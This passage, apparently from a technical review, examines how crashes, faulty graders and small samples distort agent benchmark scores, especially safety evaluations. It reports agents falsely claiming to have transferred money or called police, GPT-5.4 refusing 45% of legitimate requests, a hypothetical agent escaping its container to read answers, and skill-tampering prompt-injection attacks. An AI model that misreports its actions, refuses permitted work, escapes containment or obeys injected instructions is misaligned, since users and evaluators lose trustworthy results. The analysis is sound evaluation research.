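- Evidence Fail means that the evidence contradicts the claim.
- Unknown means that there is too little evidence to decide.

If *P* of *N* records are labelled Evidence Pass and *U* are Unknown, the share of successful runs lies in the range

$$\left[\frac{P}{N},\ \frac{P+U}{N}\right]$$

The lower end of the range counts every Unknown record as a failure, and the upper end counts every one as a success. With 60 passes, 30 failures and 10 Unknown records, the range is 60% to 70%. The range doesn't account for chance variation in the agent's runs, so it is not a confidence interval. More runs won't narrow it unless a smaller share of them is Unknown.

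The benchmark's score can also be wrong even when the range is narrow. Chen reports that Gao and Zhou checked 300 completed records from the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. One record lacked evidence of the final state, which would widen the range by only a third of a point. In 24 others, the recorded actions did not match the benchmark's verdict.

The method was designed for completed runs, but the same formula works for tasks that never ran. For GPT-4.1, *N* is 500, *U* is 23, and *P* is about 260 (54.6% of 477), so the range is 52.1% to 56.7%. OpenAI published both the lower end of this range and the 54.6% figure, which falls inside it.

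The omitted tasks were too few to reverse GPT-4.1's lead over o3-mini, which scored 49.3% in the same table. If OpenAI left out the same tasks for both models, GPT-4.1 solved about 25 more tasks than o3-mini. Even if o3-mini had solved all 23 missing tasks and GPT-4.1 none, GPT-4.1 would still have led by about two. The ten best entries in September 2026 were within 3.6 points of each other, so leaving out 23 tasks (4.6% of the benchmark) could have changed their order.

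The range becomes too wide to be useful when many runs crash. If 27% of runs crash and the agent passes 70% of the others, the range is 51% to 78%. If crashes are independent, rerunning each crashed run once would leave about 7% without a result and narrow the range to between 65% and 72%. It therefore makes sense to retry logged infrastructure errors and give a range for any that remain.

Evaluators can do this only if they keep a record of interrupted runs. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) describes a separate system, developed at Alibaba Cloud, that keeps such a record. In one experiment, two of 32 runs were interrupted. Discarding those two and reporting a pass rate for the other 30 would have hidden about six percentage points of uncertainty.

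The formula also applies to the Go patches from SWE-Bench Pro. Offline grading rejected none of the 59 that Ding and colleagues evaluated, but they could not evaluate another 13. If offline grading would have rejected all 13, the rejection rate would be 18%. The rate for the full sample could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 18%, before allowing for chance.

### A crash that made an experiment inconclusive

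To get a firmer answer, Ding and colleagues planned a second experiment on the remaining 63 Go tasks. They preregistered it, fixing the rules before collecting data. One rule required the reference solution to pass all three runs under ordinary conditions on every task in the analysis. If it failed even once, the whole experiment would be inconclusive.

Of the 63 tasks, 59 qualified for the analysis. On one of them, the reference solution failed one of its three ordinary runs, so the experiment was inconclusive after 3,237 runs and about 101 hours of container time.

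Two patches written by AI agents had also each failed one of three offline runs, and one of those patches was for the same task. All three failed runs had the same crash in the code of Teleport, a program that controls access to servers. The crash also occurred when all the packages were available, so offline grading can't have been the only cause.

Other ways of handling the crash would have produced different conclusions:

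| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the preregistered rule | Inconclusive |
| Drop the task whose reference solution failed | One task with a rejection, out of 58 |
| Rerun the crashed tests until they finish | Probably no rejections |

The researchers had predicted no rejections. They could have made that prediction come true by rerunning the crashed tests after seeing the results, but they kept to the original rule.

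### Screening tasks in advance

Ding and colleagues recommend deciding before an experiment starts how to handle intermittent crashes. One method is a stability screen, in which researchers run the reference solution *k* times under ordinary conditions and exclude any task on which it fails.

A screen reduces the risk of another inconclusive result but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference solution for one task crashes in 5% of runs. Without a screen, it has a 14% chance of crashing at least once in three runs and making the experiment inconclusive. A screen with 20 runs would fail to catch this crash 36% of the time, so the overall risk would fall to about 5%.

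A screen for flaky tasks must count every failed run. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline from the company Prime Intellect that retries failed reference runs up to ten times. A task whose grader rejected correct work half the time would pass this check in at least 99.9% of cases. Retrying may be acceptable for finding tasks that can work, but it doesn't show that their graders are reliable.

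Ding and colleagues point out that screening also changes the mix of tasks. Programs with many parallel processes or network connections are probably more likely to fail the screen, so the remaining tasks may give little evidence about how well agents handle such programs.

Evaluators should publish the list of excluded tasks and the reason for each exclusion. If a screen for flaky tasks removes 20 of 500 tasks and an agent solves 300 of the other 480, it scores 62.5% on the stable tasks. On the original benchmark, its score could be anywhere from 60% to 64%, depending on how many of the 20 removed tasks it would solve.

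## Whether noise does more harm in safety evaluations

The evidence only partly supports the claim that the same fault does more damage in a safety evaluation than in a coding benchmark. Safety scores don't seem to vary more between runs than coding scores from tests of the same size. But broken runs often make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because many safety tests count the absence of harm as a good result and an agent that crashes rarely does harm. Removing an unstable task from a coding benchmark reduces coverage somewhat, but in a safety benchmark the removed task might be one on which the agent would have done something dangerous.

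### Which way a broken run moves the result

When a run breaks, the direction of the resulting error depends on the test. In a misuse test, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. A dangerous-capability test measures whether the agent can do something risky, such as breaking into a computer. In an injection test, the user's request is harmless, but a file or message contains malicious instructions. The table shows the effect of a broken run in each of these tests, and in two others where the error is in the opposite direction.

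| Test | What the evaluator sees | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No harmful act | Too low |
| Dangerous capability | An unsolved task | Too low |
| Injection | An attack that had no effect | Too low |
| Harmless task that needs careful handling | An unfinished task | Too high, if the rules count this as unsafe |
| Finding software bugs | A crashed program | Too high, if the grader accepts any crash as a discovery |

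*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that looked safe because it stopped early. In each of the benchmark's 155 cases, an attacker has tampered with a "skill" (a reusable package of instructions and files for agents) or with the files around it. The grader looks for specific evidence that the agent did what the attacker wanted. In one run of GPT-5.5 in Codex, the model provider's safety filter flagged a possible cybersecurity risk and stopped the agent before it finished. The benchmark recorded "attack not observed", the same result as for an agent that noticed the trap and avoided it.

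The filter stopped runs only with this model and scaffold, and only among the 26 cases that involve compromised programs. In those cases, three attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and eight against GPT-5.4. If the filter stopped five runs in which the attack would have succeeded, it would account for the whole difference. The lower count may therefore make GPT-5.5 itself look safer than it is.

An agent can also look safe because it fails to act. In *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a language model impersonated relatives, colleagues and others to trick agents into sending money or revealing passwords. An attack counts as successful only if the agent makes an unauthorised transfer or leaks sensitive information. Some agents said they had transferred money or called the police when they hadn't used any tool. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims on 160 Chinese tasks, where 35% of attacks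 succeeded. *SEA* concludes that much of the model's apparent safety came from these claims. The count alone doesn't establish that, because it doesn't show how many of the claims took the place of a harmful action.

They also gave the agents legitimate requests in the same simulated applications. Most models completed more than 86% of them, so broken payment tools are unlikely to explain most of the failed attacks. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of the legitimate requests, which suggests that its low attack rate came partly from refusing too much.

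Evaluators can also check whether the agent finished the user's task. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, attacks on SkillSafetyBench succeeded in 15 of the 62 runs that completed the task (24%) and in nine of the other 93 (10%). Some of those 93 runs may have ended before the agent reached the trap. But with GPT-5.5 in Codex, the rates were 35% for completed tasks and 47% for the rest, perhaps because some attacks also caused the task to fail. Counting only completed tasks therefore doesn't reliably correct the score.

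Faults can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that writes a program to test software for bugs. The agent's own program crashes, and the grader credits the agent with finding a bug in the software. CVE-Bench had a real fault of this kind in its grader, which accepted some attacks that never ran.

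In another of their imagined examples, a badly isolated container lets the agent take control of the host machine and read the answers. The agent's perfect score doesn't measure its ability to find bugs, but the run shows that it can escape from a container. An evaluator who discarded the run as invalid would lose evidence of a different and possibly more serious risk.

### How the joint exercise marked technical failures

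*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of how technical failures affect safety scores. It reports on tests by an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. The tests aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models. One part of the exercise tested two agents, called Model A and Model B, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages and running each task once.

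Human annotators marked each run as a pass, a fail or "NA". They used "NA" when, for example, a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. If a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only by refusing outright, so a crash did not count as safe behaviour.

The pass rate was the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, including those marked NA, so technical failures made an agent look less safe. Suppose an agent refuses 40 harmful requests, carries out 50 and has technical failures on another 10. Its pass rate is 40%, although it refused 44% of the requests that the annotators could judge.

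The rules for harmless but underspecified tasks push the score further in that direction. In one type of task, an agent has to send information to someone who shares a name with other contacts, and it should ask which person the user means. If it can't use its tools, the run counts as a fail rather than NA. Model B passed 12% of such tasks in English and 48% in Chinese. Seah and colleagues attribute the low English figure mainly to failed tool calls, so much of what was scored as unsafe behaviour was inability to do the task.

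In Farsi, failed tool calls had the opposite effect and made the models look safer. When the user's request was harmless, whether or not a file contained malicious instructions, both models passed more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied these runs found many more failed tool calls in Farsi. In many cases, agents completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The team concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi rather than more cautious, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

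An overall pass rate is hard to interpret because the same kind of failure can lower the score in one scenario and raise it in another. The French team recommended examining each scenario separately.

The judge models erred mostly by being too lenient. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the two judges disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of runs. They were more lenient than the humans in most languages, although both were stricter in Chinese. In one case, a judge recognised that the agent had started a harmful task but still classified the run as an outright refusal.

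The exercise also removed the noise from tools that some of the original benchmarks simulated with a language model. The participants wrote these tools by hand to test agents consistently across languages, but this introduced some lasting faults. For example, a simulated GitHub search tool did not accept the usual syntax for finding a user's projects, which agents often tried. Translation errors also made some tools fail in one language but not another, so differences between languages may partly reflect the translations.

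### Virtual-machine faults in the hacking tests

The other part of the exercise measured hacking ability, where an unsolved task suggests that the agent is less dangerous. The participants tested two open models, E and F, on the 40 security puzzles in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode. Each model attempted each puzzle ten times.

Each model failed all ten of its attempts at Intercode's Task 7. In the transcript, the agent tried to download a file, but the virtual machine could not find the website's address. Seah and colleagues opened the same file in an ordinary browser, so the fault was probably in the test environment. An evaluator who looked only at the 20 failing scores would have concluded that the puzzle was too hard for both models.

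In Task 79, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt", but its real name was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. The transcript they published leaves some doubt, because it includes a list of files with the correct name, and the agent gave up later, after a calculation had timed out.

To estimate how common such problems were, they searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a virtual-machine fault in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In a closely related set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the puzzles and Model F solved 56.5%. If all the affected attempts would otherwise have succeeded, Model E would have scored about 72% and Model F about 74%, putting Model F ahead.

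The real effect was probably much smaller, since an error message doesn't prove that the error caused the failure. Such signs can be misleading. In the same exercise, Model E had used up its token allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the allowance produced almost no additional successes.

The statistical analysis did not include a term for the virtual-machine faults, so it doesn't show how much they mattered. It estimated the effects of the benchmark, model, temperature, prompt, tools and number of tokens. Of these, the choice of benchmark had the largest effect.

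A separate scan by a language model found problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks and in very few easy ones. Tasks counted as hard if the agents solved them less than half the time, so the lack of internet access may itself have made them hard, in which case the test underestimates the models' hacking ability. Or agents may have tried to search the web only when they were already stuck, in which case the test may be accurate.

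UK AISI suggests considering whether to exclude tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of such faults. Excluding them is better than treating the failures as evidence that the agents lack the ability. But if the excluded tasks are those that need internet access, the score on the remaining tasks is little evidence about attacks that use the internet. Repairing the tasks would avoid this problem.

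### What zero incidents can show

Safety evaluators often want to know whether a harmful act is rare enough to accept. If *n* independent runs produce no harm, the earlier formula for patches that all passed gives the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful acts. When *n* is large, that limit is close to a simpler expression:

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 runs produce no incidents, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would cause 10,000 incidents a day.

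Now suppose that a fraction *f* of the runs break at random before the agent can do any harm, and the evaluator counts them as safe. Only *n*(1 − *f*) runs provide evidence, so the limit rises to

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n(1-f)}$$

The table shows the effect on a test with 300 runs. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least one incident if the agent would do harm in 1% of working runs.

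| Runs that silently break | Upper limit after zero incidents | Chance of seeing an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 95% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 94% |
| 27% | 1.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 78% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 26% |

The 27% row matches the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which Buchanan and colleagues found infrastructure problems. Even that many random failures would weaken the conclusion only moderately. An evaluator who knew the failure rate could compensate by doing 411 runs instead of 300.

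Random failures reduce safety and capability measurements by the same proportion. If 5% of runs break, a harmful agent's measured incident rate falls from 2% to 1.9%, and a coding agent's measured success rate also falls by a twentieth. This arithmetic is therefore no reason to think that random noise is worse in safety tests.

Failures that depend on what the agent does are much more dangerous. Suppose an agent would cause harm in 10 of 1,000 runs, always by using a program that needs a lot of memory. If the container's memory limit stops the program every time, only 1% of runs crash, but the evaluator sees no harm. The formula with *f* = 1% would put the upper limit on the rate of harm at 0.3%, although the true rate on a machine with enough memory is 1%.

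A fault that affects every run can make the calculation meaningless. After ten failures at Task 7, the exact formula would put a model's success rate at no more than 26%. But if the virtual machine could never download the file, those failures are not evidence of whether the model could solve the puzzle.

Small errors also matter more when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a company adds safeguards if a model can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that would otherwise solve 55% of them would score 49.5% if a tenth of its runs crashed at random, so the company would not add the safeguards. The same error on a coding benchmark might only move the model down a leaderboard.

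Developers may also look less carefully for faults in safety evaluations. They have a good reason to inspect the failed runs when their model does unexpectedly badly on a coding benchmark, but less reason to check whether a safety test worked when their model appears safe.

### How much safety scores vary between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often chat models change their response to the same harmful request. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. At temperature 0 alone, it changed for 5% to 12%.

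Some of this variation came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer with all five seeds for 154 requests, but the judge changed its label for nine of them. Many other changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The least stable requests were not the most dangerous. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. These models also gave single answers without using tools, so the results don't show how much instability an agent's environment would add.

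Larsen found that a single answer from Llama matched the most common label among all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. But a model can still pose a risk when its most common response to a harmful request is refusal. If it complies 10% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting help. Among requests that received at least one fully compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two.

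Jin and colleagues ran 60 of their cases three times with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, so the success rate had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Results for groups of ten cases varied more, and one group went from two successful attacks in the first run to six in each of the others.

They also divided the 60 cases into 30 categories of two and found that the counts in 27 categories varied by at most one case across the three runs. That is weak evidence of stability, because a category would vary that little 72% of the time even if each result were a coin flip. Sixteen categories had identical counts in all three runs, which is stronger evidence because coin flips would produce identical counts in a given category only 16% of the time.

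He and colleagues ran six combinations of model and task group three times each. The standard deviations of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1. The published rates are consistent with groups of about ten and six tasks. If the groups were that size, the largest standard deviation came from four successful attacks in one run and six in each of the other two. Ten independent tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points, so 11.5 is not surprising.

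The standard deviation of a score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so we can compare tests of different sizes by estimating what each figure would be with 500 tasks of the same kind. The last column of the table gives these estimates.

| Test | Tasks | Standard deviation | Scaled to 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, median configuration | 500 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
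| SkillSafetyBench | 60 | 3.8 points | 1.3 points |
| SEA, least stable group | About 10 | 11.5 points | 1.6 points |

In this comparison, the safety tests' scores vary more than the coding benchmark's, mainly because the safety tests use fewer tasks. They otherwise look no noisier. The estimates are rough, since the two safety tests had only three runs each, but they don't support the idea that safety behaviour is inherently less stable.

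Small test sets still make many safety comparisons unreliable. On the 160 Chinese tasks in SEA, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 18.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference of two tasks. Chance could easily reverse that order. Attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, and the gap between that rate and GPT-6's is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

Tests of defences have the same problem. When Jin and colleagues added safety instructions to GPT-5.4 in Codex, the number of successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 out of 60. Based on their three repeated runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 cases, so a fall of seven is encouraging but not conclusive. With a set of automatic restrictions in Claude Code, tested with another model, the number rose from 19 to 20, a difference easily explained by chance.

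The joint exercise found that uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be a sensible number for estimating an average, but it is a poor one for judging what an agent could do at its best. Over ten attempts per puzzle, Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, and Model F did so for 45. If an agent solves a puzzle in 5% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 23% with five attempts and 40% with ten.

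An attacker may need only one success, so Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result and the frequency of serious failures as well as the average. The worst result tends to get worse with more runs, so evaluators can compare it between agents only if they run each agent the same number of times.

### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers could test whether the same fault does more harm in a safety evaluation by planting it in both safety evaluations and other benchmarks. Chen did something similar by inserting faults into τ-bench's grader, but safety researchers would also need to break the environment while the agent is working.

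In a small experiment of this kind, participants in the joint exercise removed the agents' Python tool but left it in the instructions. The agents often got around this by running Python from the command line, and the change had no statistically significant effect on success. On Intercode, however, token use rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so a tight token limit could have caused failures.

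A fuller experiment would use the same agents and containers for coding tasks, hacking tasks and harmful requests. The harness would break 10% of runs at random, for example by killing the container or disconnecting the network. Evaluators would score every run without knowing which ones were broken. If the rates of coding success, hacking success and harmful acts all fell by about a tenth, random faults would be no worse in safety tests than in coding tests. The researchers would also record how many broken runs the evaluators labelled safe, unsafe or impossible to judge.

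In another version, the harness would cause a fault only when the agent downloaded a program or used a lot of memory. If these faults hid harmful acts more often than coding successes, that would support the view that faults are worse in safety tests because they interrupt the actions that matter most.

The researchers could also test an agent programmed to do something harmful in 2% of its runs. In 300 working runs, they should see about six incidents, and the chance of seeing none is only 0.2%. If half the runs silently broke, that chance would rise to 5%. The experiment would show whether the evaluators noticed the broken runs before declaring the agent safe.

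Evaluators can already use a simpler check, similar to running a coding task's reference solution. They could run a script that performs the harmful act in the simulated environment and confirm that the grader detects it. If the script fails, they can't treat an agent's failure to do harm as evidence of safety. On Task 7, a script that followed the known solution would have failed at the download and revealed the fault before either model was tested.
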